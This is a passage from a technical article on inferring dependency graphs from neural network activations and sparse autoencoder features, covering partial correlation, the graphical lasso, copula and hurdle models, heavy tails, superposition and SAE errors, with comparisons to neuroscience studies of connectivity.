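If x′ is an exact copy of x, no amount of data can show whether y reads x or x′. The graphical lasso and Gslope would still return an invertible Θ, but the penalty would determine how the dependence is divided between the two copies. The lasso and SLOPE treat nearly identical predictors differently, so the two graphs could differ for reasons unrelated to the network. Recording what each layer adds to the stream, instead of the running total, would be better because it avoids most of the copying. However, a unit that computes an exact linear function of the recorded values would still make Σ singular.

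### The same weights on different data

A and C were independent in the common-effect example, but that is a property of the data. If their correlation in the data is ρ, their entry in Θ becomes

Θ_AC = 1 − ρ/(1 − ρ²)

The 1 comes from the shared target, and the rest comes from the data. With both weights into B fixed at 1, the partial correlation between A and C is −0.5 when ρ is zero, zero when ρ is about 0.62, and 0.32 when ρ is 0.8. The partial correlation between A and B also changes, from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.51 at ρ = 0.8, although the weight between them stays the same.

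A graph estimated from source code may differ from one estimated from news articles, even for the same model. A graph estimated from a mixture of both kinds of text can also contain edges that appear in neither separate graph. For example, two features that are independent within each kind of text become correlated in the mixture if both are more active in code. Anyone who reports a dependency graph of a network should therefore also describe the data used to estimate it.

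### Tests against biological wiring

Neuroscientists have tried to infer connections from recorded activity for decades, and they can sometimes check the results against a known circuit. *Inference of synaptic connectivity and external variability in neural microcircuits* (Baker, Froudarakis and colleagues, 2020) approximates Θ for spiking neurons with nearly the same formula. If the outside inputs are independent and equally variable, each off-diagonal entry is the effect of the direct connections plus a term for shared targets, which the paper treats as noise.

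They then simulated random networks of 2,000 neurons and ranked all pairs by their exact precision values, so there was no sampling error. They scored the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair ranks above a randomly chosen unconnected one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The ranking scored 0.61 when the connection strengths varied little and 0.59 when they varied a lot.

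Much of the difficulty came from mixing excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which shift the precision values in opposite directions. In the network with more variable strengths, ranking each combination of cell types separately raised the score to 0.74 for excitatory pairs and 0.85 for inhibitory pairs. For mixed pairs it was 0.83, after an adjustment that ignored the sign. This improvement may not carry over to artificial networks, where neurons can't be separated into these types because a single neuron can have both positive and negative outgoing weights.

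Strong correlations cause a further problem when the statistical model is wrong. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, simulated neurons arranged in a ring. Every neuron had the same pattern of connections, and a single parameter scaled the strength of all the connections, as Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) explains. Varying this parameter changed the correlations but not which neurons were connected. When the connections were strong, a wide range of inference methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

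Das and Fiete conclude that this bias would remain even with unlimited data from every cell, because it comes from a mismatch between the real dynamics and the model used for inference. They simulated recurrent networks, so their results do not measure how large the bias would be in a feedforward network. But a feedforward network can also meet both conditions for the bias, since its units can be strongly correlated and its computation can be nonlinear in a way the Gaussian model does not match.

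The preprint *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* suggests suppressing the network's activity with a simple outside signal and recording soon afterwards, while the network is far from its usual state. It also suggests injecting strong noise. Adding noise would be easy in an artificial network, and independent noise in every unit would also make Σ invertible. However, the graph would then describe the network with the added noise, which may behave differently from the original.

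Timing can also help separate direct effects from indirect ones. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, show that direct connections produce faster peaks in spike correlations than paths through other neurons do. They simulated 1,000 neurons, recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours and estimated the connections from the high-frequency part of the correlations. The method does not require recording the whole network. A transformer produces one activation per unit for each token, so it has no fast and slow peaks to compare.

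A method that ignores timing can fail even on a tiny circuit. According to Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful prediction of a physiological circuit with known connectivity*, linear models typically fail to identify the connections in a three-neuron circuit from the crab's digestive system, but a model of the individual spike times was more successful.

Studies of the human brain compare activity in whole regions with nerve fibres traced by MRI. Liégeois, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting correlation-based functional connectivity and its relationship with structural connectivity*, studied 360 regions in 100 people. With at least five minutes of recording, the precision matrix matched the traced fibres better than the correlation matrix did.

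How closely Θ matches the connections depends on how fast the outside input fluctuates. In a linear model with symmetric connections, Θ is proportional to the connection matrix if the input fluctuates much faster than signals travel between regions. If the input fluctuates much more slowly, Θ is proportional to the square of that matrix, which also links regions that share a target. A feedforward network resembles the slow case, since its formula for Θ also multiplies the weights by themselves.

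Santucci, Jimenez-Marin and colleagues (2025), in *Partial correlation as a tool for mapping functional-structural correspondence*, compared groups of regions instead of single connections, using 183 regions and 652 time points from each of 136 people. When the researchers inverted the sample covariance without regularization, partial correlations matched the anatomical groups much worse than ordinary correlations did. With most forms of regularization, partial correlations matched better than ordinary correlations did, but only after the researchers also removed the weaker edges. The advantage of partial correlation therefore depended on how well the researchers estimated it.

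*Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain* (Liu, Luppi et al., 2025) compared 239 measures of dependence in 326 people. Precision was among the measures that best fitted the anatomical connections, but no measure explained more than about 25% of their variance. MRI only estimates these connections, so errors in the estimates may account for some of the mismatch.

The roundworm *C. elegans* allows a stricter comparison, because researchers have mapped all the connections between its neurons. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that a 2021 study found no correlation between this map and recorded activity, and that an independent team replicated the result. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and measured the responses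 of the others. It covered 23,433 pairs of neurons and found a reliable response in 1,310, or 6%. A model built from the wiring map predicted the sizes of the responses poorly.

Some of the disagreement has a biological cause that artificial networks lack. Worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that diffuse to other cells, and a wiring map leaves out this signaling. In an artificial network, the program and its weights specify every route a signal can take.

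But the responding neuron was on average 2.1 connections away from the stimulated one, so many of the responses probably travelled through other neurons. In an artificial network too, changing one unit and watching another measures the total effect over all paths. To isolate a direct interaction, the experimenter must also hold the units in between fixed, which is much easier in an artificial network than in a worm.

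The wiring still affected the worm's activity, even though the two maps looked different. In later work by the same group, a model restricted to the known connections predicted many of the responses, including some between neurons with no direct connection. The Transmitter reports that the model did poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring. Similarly, a dependency graph could look nothing like a network's weights and still correctly describe the activity those weights produce.

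### What the graph can still do

The strongest argument for partial correlation is that it removes indirect links, such as the one between A and C in the chain A–B–C. This can be a large advantage when the connections are sparse. *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (2014) describes a partial-correlation method that did almost as well as the winner of a competition to recover neural connections from activity.

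Partial correlation can also remove the effect of a shared stimulus if other recorded units carry enough information about it. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports that the graphical lasso removed 99.8% of the confounding from task stimuli, in a study that used simulations and brain scans.

A missing edge may be more informative than an edge. *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits* argues that two neurons that interact directly remain dependent even after conditioning on the rest of the network and its outside input, so conditional independence can indicate that they don't interact directly. In a linear network, this inference fails only when the effects of a direct connection and shared targets cancel. An edge, even in a linear network, could reflect either a direct connection or shared targets.

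The graph can also be a useful description of activity, whatever the wiring. Liu and colleagues measured how much more similar a person's brain scans were to one another than to other people's. Precision-based measures told people apart better, scoring above 2.1 on this index compared with about 1.5 for ordinary correlation. For a language model, a graph of features could show which ones go together on real text after accounting for the others. Comparing graphs could also help locate a change. A difference larger than estimation error must come from the data if the model is fixed, or from further training if we compare the same units on the same data before and after it.

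For someone studying the computation, the graph is most useful as a list of pairs to test by intervention. Suppose a linear network has 1,000 noisy units, nearly all of which take input from five earlier units. The network has about 5,000 direct connections. Each unit's inputs also form at most ten pairs that share it as a target, which adds at most about 10,000 edges. The exact graph therefore has at most about 15,000 edges among 499,500 possible pairs. Testing only those pairs would require at most about 3% of the tests needed to check every pair, and about a third or more of them would find a direct connection, barring cancellations. In a fully connected layer, every pair of inputs shares targets, so the graph would rule out almost no pairs.

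## Activations that are mostly zero, heavy-tailed or related nonlinearly

A zero in Θ means a zero partial correlation whatever the distribution, as long as the variances are finite and Σ has an inverse. Hejný and colleagues prove that the Gslope estimate converges to the inverse of the true covariance matrix as the sample grows, even for non-Gaussian data, if the number of variables is fixed and their fourth moments are finite.

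Without the Gaussian assumption, however, Θ no longer determines conditional independence, as the example with B² showed. The error rates also change, because the penalty weights are calculated as if sample correlations varied as they do in Gaussian data.

### How activations are distributed

SAE features are far from Gaussian. In a dictionary of 65,000 features with 80 active per token, a size that He and colleagues trained, the average feature is active on 0.12% of tokens. Kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of a variable after standardizing it to mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and about 1,000 for a feature that equals 1 on 0.1% of tokens and 0 on the rest.

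Some SAE features are dense, meaning that they are active on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these features in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and found that some track a token's position or the model's uncertainty about the next token. When they removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features. This suggests that dense features come from the language model and are not an artifact of SAE training.

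Neurons in a transformer's running vector are rarely exactly zero, but a few occasionally take very large values. Suppose a neuron has standard deviation 1 on most tokens but jumps to 100 on one token in 1,000. Its overall standard deviation is then 3.3, and its correlation with a neuron that doesn't jump falls from 0.6 on ordinary tokens to 0.18 overall. If two otherwise unrelated neurons both jump this way on the same tokens, their correlation is 0.91. The estimated graph can therefore miss a real edge or include one that reflects only the rare jumps.

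### Features that never fire together

Suppose two features each fire on a share a of tokens and never fire together. If we record each as 1 or 0, their covariance is −a² and their variances are a(1 − a), so their correlation is

−a / (1 − a)

Two binary features that each fire on 0.1% of inputs, but never together, have a correlation of about −0.001, whereas two that always fire together have a correlation of 1. For rare features, correlation is therefore far more sensitive to co-occurrence than to exclusion.

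With α = 0.05, Gslope's largest weight falls to 0.001 only after about 19 million independent tokens for 100 features, or 47 million for 131,072. Even its smallest Benjamini–Hochberg weight takes 3.8 million to fall that far. Variation in how strongly the features activate weakens the correlation further. If the standard deviation of a feature's active values equals their mean, the correlation halves and the number of tokens needed quadruples.

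This is difficult mostly because the features are rare. If two of them were independent, they would fire together on only one token in a million. With 131,072 features, even a direct count of joint firings would need about 26 million tokens before a count of zero was convincing evidence against independence.

The exclusion is much easier to detect if the dictionary also contains a broader feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is an artificial benchmark for SAEs in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does, and sibling features exclude one another. Suppose "dog" and "bird" are children of "animal", and that "animal" fires on 1% of tokens and "dog" and "bird" on 0.1% each, never together. Given "animal", the partial correlation between "dog" and "bird" is −0.11, because each fires on 10% of the tokens where "animal" does. The noise in the estimate also grows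 about tenfold, since only those tokens carry information about the pair. A test that allows for this would still need about 380,000 tokens instead of 47 million.

This requires a reliable "animal" feature, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SAEs struggle with hierarchies of this kind.

Rare features can also produce too many false edges, even when the tokens are independent. Suppose 16,384 unrelated features each fire on exactly 1,000 of a million tokens. Two of them fire together on one token on average, and eight joint firings are enough to exceed the largest weight of 0.0062. About one pair in 100,000 fires together that often, so more than 1,000 of the 134 million pairs would exceed a weight meant to let through 0.1 pairs on average. The shuffling method for setting the cutoff avoids this problem because it keeps each feature's firing rate.

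### Relations among three or more features

Some relations do not appear in the covariance matrix. Suppose A and B are independent features that each fire on half of all tokens, and C fires when exactly one of them does (exclusive or). Knowing A alone does not help predict C, because B is equally likely to be on or off. The same holds for every other pair, so Σ and Θ are both diagonal and the graph is empty. But any two of the features determine the third, so the correct conditional-independence graph has all three edges, and estimating Σ from more data would not recover them.

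The exact cancellation depends on how often the features fire. If A and B each fire on 0.1% of tokens, they almost never fire together, so C is nearly the same as "A or B" and its correlation with each is about 0.71. Exclusive-or relations are therefore likely to be hidden mainly among dense features.

Loh and Wainwright (2013) showed in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* that, for binary variables, the inverse covariance matrix gives the right graph when that graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops. More generally, this holds when the graph consists of fully connected groups that join at single variables.

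The chain A–B–C shows why. If B is 0 or 1, the expected value of A given B takes only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Removing the linear effect of B therefore removes its whole effect on the average of A, so the A–C entry of Θ is zero. The earlier example with B² failed because B took many values and its effect was not linear.

Loops are a problem because it can take more than one variable to separate a pair. In the ring 1–2–3–4–1, variables 2 and 4 are independent given both 1 and 3. But the expected value of variable 2 may depend on the product of variables 1 and 3, which a linear prediction from the two separately misses. In Loh and Wainwright's example of such a ring, Θ is about −5.4 for each true edge and −0.17 for each missing one. The corresponding partial correlations are 0.105 and 0.003, so a minimum edge strength would remove the false edges here.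 Without that minimum, the graphical lasso would report them given enough data, and Loh and Wainwright conclude that it is inconsistent in general for graphs with loops.

One fix is to add products of variables to the data. If we include the product of variables 1 and 3 in the ring, the entry for 2 and 4 becomes exactly zero, but the entry for 1 and 3 does not. Choosing the right products requires knowing something about the graph in advance, so Loh and Wainwright also propose regressing each variable on all products of up to d others, where d is the largest number of neighbours a variable can have.

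Products can also reveal an exclusive-or relation. The theory requires every combination of values to have positive probability, so suppose C flips at random on 10% of tokens. All pairs remain uncorrelated, but the expected value of C is

0.1 + 0.8A + 0.8B − 1.6AB

A regression that includes AB finds this relation. However, 16,384 features have about 730 billion three-way products, so the method is practical only if most candidates are discarded first. To do this, Loh and Wainwright kept only the features most correlated with the target, but this would discard the inputs of an exclusive-or.

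In their simulations on grids, chains and random graphs, nodewise logistic regression recovered the graph about as well. It predicts the probability that one variable is on from the values of the others. It is the simpler choice for binary records because it needs no product terms if the variables interact only in pairs, but it would also fail to detect the exclusive-or.

### SAEs that keep a fixed number of features

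A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features on each token, so one feature can push another out. If exactly k features are active on every token and we record only whether each is on or off, this competition makes the partial correlation −1 for every pair of features whose records the other features do not already determine. From the other features' records, we can work out how many of the pair are active, so the errors in predicting the two from those records must add up to zero.

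Ordinary correlations barely show this dependence. If all 16,384 features are interchangeable, each pair has a correlation of about −0.00006. Given the exact Σ, Gslope with weights for a million tokens would return an empty graph, because every correlation is far below the smallest weight. Inverting the sample covariance matrix, which seemed the best starting point for large samples, would fail because the matrix is singular. Leaving out d of the features makes the matrix invertible but gives every remaining pair a partial correlation of

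−1 / (d + 1)

This is −0.5 if we leave out one feature and −0.01 if we leave out 100.

Recording the strength of each feature loosens the constraint, since the strengths don't add up to a fixed number, but the features still compete. A BatchTopK SAE fixes the total number of active features over a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty have no fixed count.

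A Matching Pursuit SAE, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested, creates a different dependence. It picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, so each choice affects all the later ones. Checking whether a negative edge between two features also appears with an SAE that has no such rule would help show whether the rule caused it.

### Ranks and hidden Gaussian variables

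A Gaussian copula is a natural choice for neurons with occasional extreme values. It assumes that each recorded variable is an increasing function of a hidden variable, and that the hidden variables are jointly Gaussian. *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) describes this model, also called the nonparanormal, alongside versions for binary data and data with many zeros. Strictly increasing functions do not change which variables are conditionally independent, so the recorded and hidden variables have the same graph.

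We can estimate the hidden correlations from ranks, without knowing the functions. Kendall's τ for two neurons is the share of token pairs on which they change in the same direction, minus the share on which they change in opposite directions. The hidden correlation is sin(πτ/2), and a matrix of these values can replace S in Gslope. In large samples, the standard deviation of this estimate for two unrelated variables is about 5% larger than that of an ordinary correlation for Gaussian data, so the weights should be about 5% larger too.

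For the two unrelated neurons that jumped together on one token in 1,000, this estimate is about 0.003 instead of 0.91, because it depends on the frequency of the jumps and no longer on their size.

Rank correlations fail for sparse features because most values are tied at zero. If two features are identical and active on 0.1% of tokens, both features are zero at both tokens in 99.8% of token pairs. Counting ties as zero, Kendall's τ is only 0.002, and the formula sin(πτ/2) gives a correlation of 0.003 instead of 1. *A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024) calls the ordinary copula invalid for data with an excess of zeros.

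A truncated copula accounts for the ties. *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types* (2018) developed it for data such as counts of gut microbes, where many values are zero. The hidden variable W_j becomes visible only above a threshold c_j:

X_j = W_j if W_j > c_j, and 0 otherwise

A bridge function gives the expected τ for each hidden correlation and share of zeros. The method computes τ from the data and finds the correlation whose expected τ is closest to it. *Truncated Gaussian copula principal component analysis* (2025) uses this method to study gut microbes in children with leukaemia. To build a graph, *Phylogenetically informed Bayesian truncated copula graphical models for microbial association networks* (2021) estimates a sparse precision matrix for the hidden variables.

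In *Graph estimation for Gaussian data zero-inflated by double truncation*, Gégout-Petit, Gueudin-Muller and Karmann (2019) use likelihood instead of ranks to estimate each hidden covariance from the two variables concerned, then apply the graphical lasso. They prove that, for Gaussian variables cut off on both sides, the method recovers the hidden graph as the sample grows.

The hidden graph can differ from the graph of the recorded values. Suppose the hidden variables form the chain A–B–C with correlations of 0.6 between neighbours, and B is active on 0.1% of tokens. When B's recorded value is zero, we know only that its hidden value is below a high threshold. On those tokens, the hidden values of A and C have a correlation of 0.358, almost the same as the overall 0.36. The hidden graph has no edge between A and C, but B's recorded activations explain almost none of the dependence between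 them.

Some SAEs work almost exactly as the truncated copula assumes. They compute a weighted sum for each feature and keep it only if it exceeds a threshold. Researchers can record these sums directly instead of estimating the hidden variables. But a large dictionary has more sums than the layer has neurons, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. If the sums are the hidden Gaussian variables, the precision matrix that the truncated copula is meant to estimate does not exist.

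Mutual exclusion is another poor fit. Two rare features never fire together only if their hidden correlation is exactly −1. Three features cannot all exclude one another this way, because if A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A and C are the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark thresholds correlated Gaussian variables, but adds the exclusion and parent rules as separate steps.

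### Modelling the zeros separately

A hurdle model describes whether a variable is active and how strong it is as two related quantities. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, introduced one for measurements of gene activity in single cells, where many genes show no activity. If y contains the measured values and v records each variable as 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the log-density is

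vᵀGv + vᵀHy − ½ yᵀKy − constant

The matrix G describes which variables tend to be active together, H relates whether one variable is active to the strength of another, and K plays the role of a precision matrix for the strengths of the active variables. Two variables have no edge only if four entries are all zero, one in G, one in K and two in H, because H need not be symmetric.

A single correlation can miss dependence that the hurdle model would detect. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens and fire together on 2%, twice as often as chance would predict. If each has strength 1 when it fires alone and 0.66 when both fire, their covariance is almost exactly zero, because the weaker activations offset the extra joint firings. The hurdle model can represent these two effects separately with G and H.

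McDavid and colleagues estimate the graph one variable at a time, with a penalty that removes all four numbers for a pair together. They scale the penalty because effects on the odds of being active and on strength have different units. In simulations on data from the hurdle model, this method could find more true edges than the other methods when each was tuned to keep the FDR below 10%. Logistic regression did better when only the on/off pattern carried information. With 100 samples of a 500-gene network modelled on *E. coli*, every method except the hurdle model had an FDR above 20%.

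The ordinary Gaussian method and logistic regression gave similar networks on measurements of 65 genes in human immune cells. The gap between zero and the active values was large compared with the variation among the active values, so the Gaussian method mostly detected which genes were active together. The same would probably happen with SAE features, and a graph based on their raw activations would then give little information about whether one feature activates strongly when another does.

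Rare features provide little data on strength. If two unrelated features are each active on 0.1% of tokens, we would expect them to be active together about 100 times in 100 million tokens, but only once in a million, which is far too few to estimate their entry in K. A dictionary of 16,384 features requires about 537 million interaction parameters. McDavid and colleagues applied their method to as many as 4,431 genes, but with only 65 cells, and they did not try to choose the correct number of edges.

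The model also assumes that active values are Gaussian, which is at best an approximation because SAE activations are positive. It further assumes that variables interact only in pairs, which rules out exclusive-or relationships.

Yu, Drton and Shojaie (2020) extended hurdle models to directed graphs in *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data*. They showed that, under an assumption they describe as weak, the data determine the exact directions of the edges, which Gaussian data generally do not. This may matter less for neural networks, where the order of the layers already gives the direction.

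### Tslope and heavy tails

Tslope replaces the Gaussian distribution with a multivariate t distribution, which produces extreme values more often. Riccobello and colleagues write each observation as

X = μ + W/√τ

where W is Gaussian and τ is a random positive number. A small τ makes every variable more variable on that observation. The parameter ν, called the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are, with smaller values giving heavier tails. Riccobello and colleagues treat ν as known, because estimating it makes the method less robust.

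The algorithm, called expectation–maximisation (EM), alternates between estimating τ and estimating Θ. For p variables and n observations x_j, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the distance δ_j = (x_j − μ)ᵀΘ(x_j − μ) of each observation from the centre, and the expected value of its τ, which is τ̂_j = (ν + p)/(ν + δ_j).
2. Set μ to the average of the observations weighted by τ̂_j, and compute S = (1/n) Σ_j τ̂_j (x_j − μ)(x_j − μ)ᵀ.
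3. Apply Gslope to S to obtain a new Θ. Stop when Θ barely changes.

With ν = 4 and 100 variables, an observation at distance 100 has a weight of 1, while one at distance 1,000 has a weight of about 0.1. An extreme observation therefore cannot dominate S, but every round requires a complete Gslope fit.

Hejný and colleagues calculated how much heavy tails harm Gslope when the data follow a t distribution with ν > 4. After rescaling the data so that Gslope estimates the right Θ, the covariance of the noise in the limit theorem rises from C to

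C + (2/(ν − 4)) × (C + ¼ vec(Σ)vec(Σ)ᵀ)

where vec(Σ) is Σ written as one long vector. The inflation factor 2/(ν − 4) is 2 at ν = 5 and 1/3 at ν = 10. For two uncorrelated variables, the variance of the sample correlation is therefore three times its Gaussian value at ν = 5, and 4/3 times at ν = 10.

This can produce many false edges. In large samples with ν = 5, about 53 of 4,950 uncorrelated pairs would exceed a Bonferroni weight meant to let through 0.05 pairs on average. The heavier tails make chance correlations between these uncorrelated variables larger.

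In Hejný and colleagues' comparison, Gslope had a much larger error than Tslope at ν = 5, but was slightly more accurate at ν = 10. At ν = 1,000 the two were indistinguishable. Tslope is thus a clear improvement only when the tails are quite heavy. Hejný and colleagues attribute Gslope's advantage at ν = 10 to a correction term in Tslope's limiting distribution that depends on 1/(ν + p + 2). The penalty must also contribute, because without one Tslope would be maximum likelihood with the correct distribution, which has the smallest possible error in large samples.

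When ν is 4 or below, the fourth moments are infinite, so the theorem no longer covers Gslope. Tslope's limit theorem does not require finite fourth moments. Tslope did best in the simulations with ν = 4.

Riccobello and colleagues interpret a missing edge as a zero partial correlation because a zero in Θ does not mean conditional independence, even when the t model is correct. All the variables on a token share the same τ, so a large value of one makes large values of the others more likely, even if they are uncorrelated.

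The shared τ suits data in which whole tokens are unusual. When only one neuron has an extreme value on a token, ranks work better than the shared τ, which lowers the weight of the whole token and so also discounts good data about the other neurons.

For sparse features, Tslope gives the least weight to the tokens that matter most, the few on which a rare feature is active, because it treats them as outliers. Suppose 16,384 features are roughly independent and one of them is active on one token in 100,000. After scaling to variance 1, its active value is about 316, which adds about 100,000 to the token's distance δ_j. A typical token has a distance of about 16,000, so with ν = 4 the token with the rare feature gets a weight of about 0.14, compared with about 1 for a typical token.

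## Superposition and hidden common causes

Even if activations were exactly Gaussian, an edge between two neurons could reflect only how the network stores its features, because one neuron usually carries parts of several features. Using features as nodes avoids this problem but adds the errors of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Both kinds of graph can also contain edges between nodes that share an unrecorded cause.

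### Neurons that share features

Suppose two neurons represent three independent features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each with variance 1, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The first neuron's activation is f₁ + f₃/√2 and the second's is f₂ + f₃/√2.

| | Σ: neuron 1 | Σ: neuron 2 | Θ: neuron 1 | Θ: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

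The partial correlation is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so the graph has an edge. But the features are independent and neither neuron affects the other. The neurons are correlated only because the third feature contributes to both.

The edge disappears if the same features lie at 120 degrees to one another, along (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The second feature contributes −√3/4 to the covariance between the neurons and the third contributes +√3/4, so the two cancel. The first neuron mixes all three features and the second mixes two of them, so a missing edge doesn't show that two neurons carry different features.

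In general, the covariance matrix of the neurons is DCDᵀ, where the columns of D are the feature directions and C is the covariance matrix of the features. An edge between neurons therefore reflects both the overlap of the feature directions on the neuron axes, weighted by each feature's variance, and any real dependence between the features. These two influences can offset each other. In the first example, a correlation of −0.5 between f₁ and f₂ would bring the covariance between the neurons to zero and hide the dependence. The absence of an edge at 120 degrees also depends on the data. On text that doubles the variance of the second feature, the neurons have a correlation of −0.22.

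The axes of a transformer's residual stream are largely arbitrary, because rotating the stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it to match would not change the model's output. Rotating it to the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated, would remove every edge from the graph.

### More readouts than neurons

The simplest way to measure a feature is to project the activation vector onto the feature's direction, which is called a linear readout. Three linear readouts from two neurons cannot vary independently. If the three feature directions are 120 degrees apart, the readouts always add up to zero, so their covariance matrix is singular and the precision matrix Θ does not exist. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, so their readouts would have zero variance in at least 15,616 independent directions.

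The graphical lasso still returns a graph, but its edges depend on the penalty λ. At 120 degrees, every pair of readouts has a correlation of −0.5. The graphical lasso gives each pair a partial correlation of −0.96 with λ = 0.01, −0.67 with λ = 0.1 and −0.43 with λ = 0.2, and it returns no edges when λ is 0.5 or more. Gslope gives the same results if its weights average λ, because it makes the three entries equal. The features are independent, so all these edges are false if read as edges between features. More data would make them stronger, because the penalty weights shrink as the sample grows.

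An SAE's nonlinearity largely relieves this problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes an SAE encoder as a linear readout followed by a projection onto a set of allowed activations. A ReLU SAE allows only nonnegative activations, and a TopK SAE also allows at most k of them to be nonzero. Different tokens activate different sets of features, so the exact linear relation among the readouts does not hold for the activations across all tokens.

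In the 120-degree example, a ReLU makes Σ invertible but does not make the features' activations independent. It removes the interference when only one feature is active, but if two are active with strength 1, their readouts are only 1/2 each. If the features fire independently, each on 10% of tokens, their activations after the ReLU have a correlation of −0.076. At 1% of tokens, the correlation is −0.0075, which is still larger in magnitude than 0.0062, Gslope's largest weight for 16,384 features and a million independent tokens. The numbers in a real dictionary would differ because a trained SAE also has biases, and features in a larger space usually overlap less.

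An SAE's nonlinearity also affects which nodes a graph can have. Hindupur and colleagues argue that ReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK SAEs can handle some curved boundaries, but have trouble when some concepts need more dimensions than others.

### How SAEs distort dependence

In tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, SAEs recover them imperfectly. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the best SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 when each SAE feature served as a detector for the true feature it matched best, compared with 0.974 for logistic regressions trained on the correct answers. In a test with independent features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The two tests used different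 set-ups and measures, so their numbers are not comparable, but in both, good reconstruction did not guarantee the right features.

Some of these errors change the dependence between features in predictable ways. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes one such error, called feature hedging. An SAE with too few features to represent everything can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing part of a missing feature into a correlated feature that it does represent. Chanin et al. trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two true features, the second of which fired only when the first did. The SAE learned a direction that mixed the two, with about a quarter as much weight on the second as on the first. It mixed in a negative amount of the second feature when the two were negatively correlated, and learned the first feature correctly when they were independent.

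Hedging can strengthen a false edge. Suppose f₁ and f₂ each have a correlation of 0.3 with f₃ and are otherwise unrelated, and all three have variance 1. If the SAE has no feature for f₃, a correlation of 0.09 remains between f₁ and f₂. If the SAE also hedges by mixing a quarter of f₃ into each of them, the correlation rises to 0.25.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to trained SAEs and continued training. They then measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2b, this movement was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but some also occurred in SAEs with 65,536 features.

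Making the SAE wider increases a different error, feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one fires. For example, a feature for US cities may fail to fire on "New York" because that city has its own feature. In the earlier example, if "dog" and "bird" both absorb "animal", the correlation between "animal" and "dog" falls from 0.31 to −0.003, and the graph loses the edge between them. The partial correlation between "dog" and "bird" also shrinks, from −0.11 to about −0.001, because "animal" no longer fires when either of them does.

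Features also miss tokens for less obvious reasons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with clear interpretations, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, so most of the misses were not due to poor imitations. On average, features in wider SAEs fired on a smaller share of the new texts.

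An SAE feature that fails to fire on some of the tokens where it should is a poor control variable. In the chain A–B–C with correlations of 0.6 between neighbours, suppose B is a rare feature and its SAE version fires on only a random half of the tokens where B is present. Controlling for the SAE version leaves a partial correlation of 0.22 between A and C, whereas controlling for B itself would leave zero.

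Wide dictionaries can also split one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.6 with a rare feature B, and B splits into ten equally common parts that never fire together. If A is equally related to all ten, its partial correlation with each part is only about 0.23. The graph then has ten weaker edges instead of one, and a cutoff on edge strength might remove them all.

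### Near-duplicates

Two features with nearly the same activations hide each other's edges. Fan, Joe and Park (2023), in *Vine dependence graphs with latent variables as summaries for gene expression data*, give the formula for a partial correlation with one control variable:

ρ_{ij·k} = (ρ_ij − ρ_ik ρ_jk) / √((1 − ρ_ik²)(1 − ρ_jk²))

Suppose A has a correlation of 0.6 with B, and the dictionary also contains B′, a near-duplicate of B with the same correlation with A. Without B′, the partial correlation between A and B would be 0.6.

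| Correlation between B and B′ | Partial correlation, B and B′ | Partial correlation, A and either copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

The strongest edge in the graph joins the two copies and reflects only redundancy in the dictionary. When the copies have a correlation of 0.99, A's edge to either one is so weak that a minimum strength of 0.1 would remove it, even though A is as closely related to B as before.

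Small differences between the copies can also make the edges misleading. If A's correlations with B and B′ are 0.61 and 0.59, and the copies have a correlation of 0.99, the partial correlations are 0.23 and −0.12. In the graph, A would appear to have opposite relations with two almost identical features.

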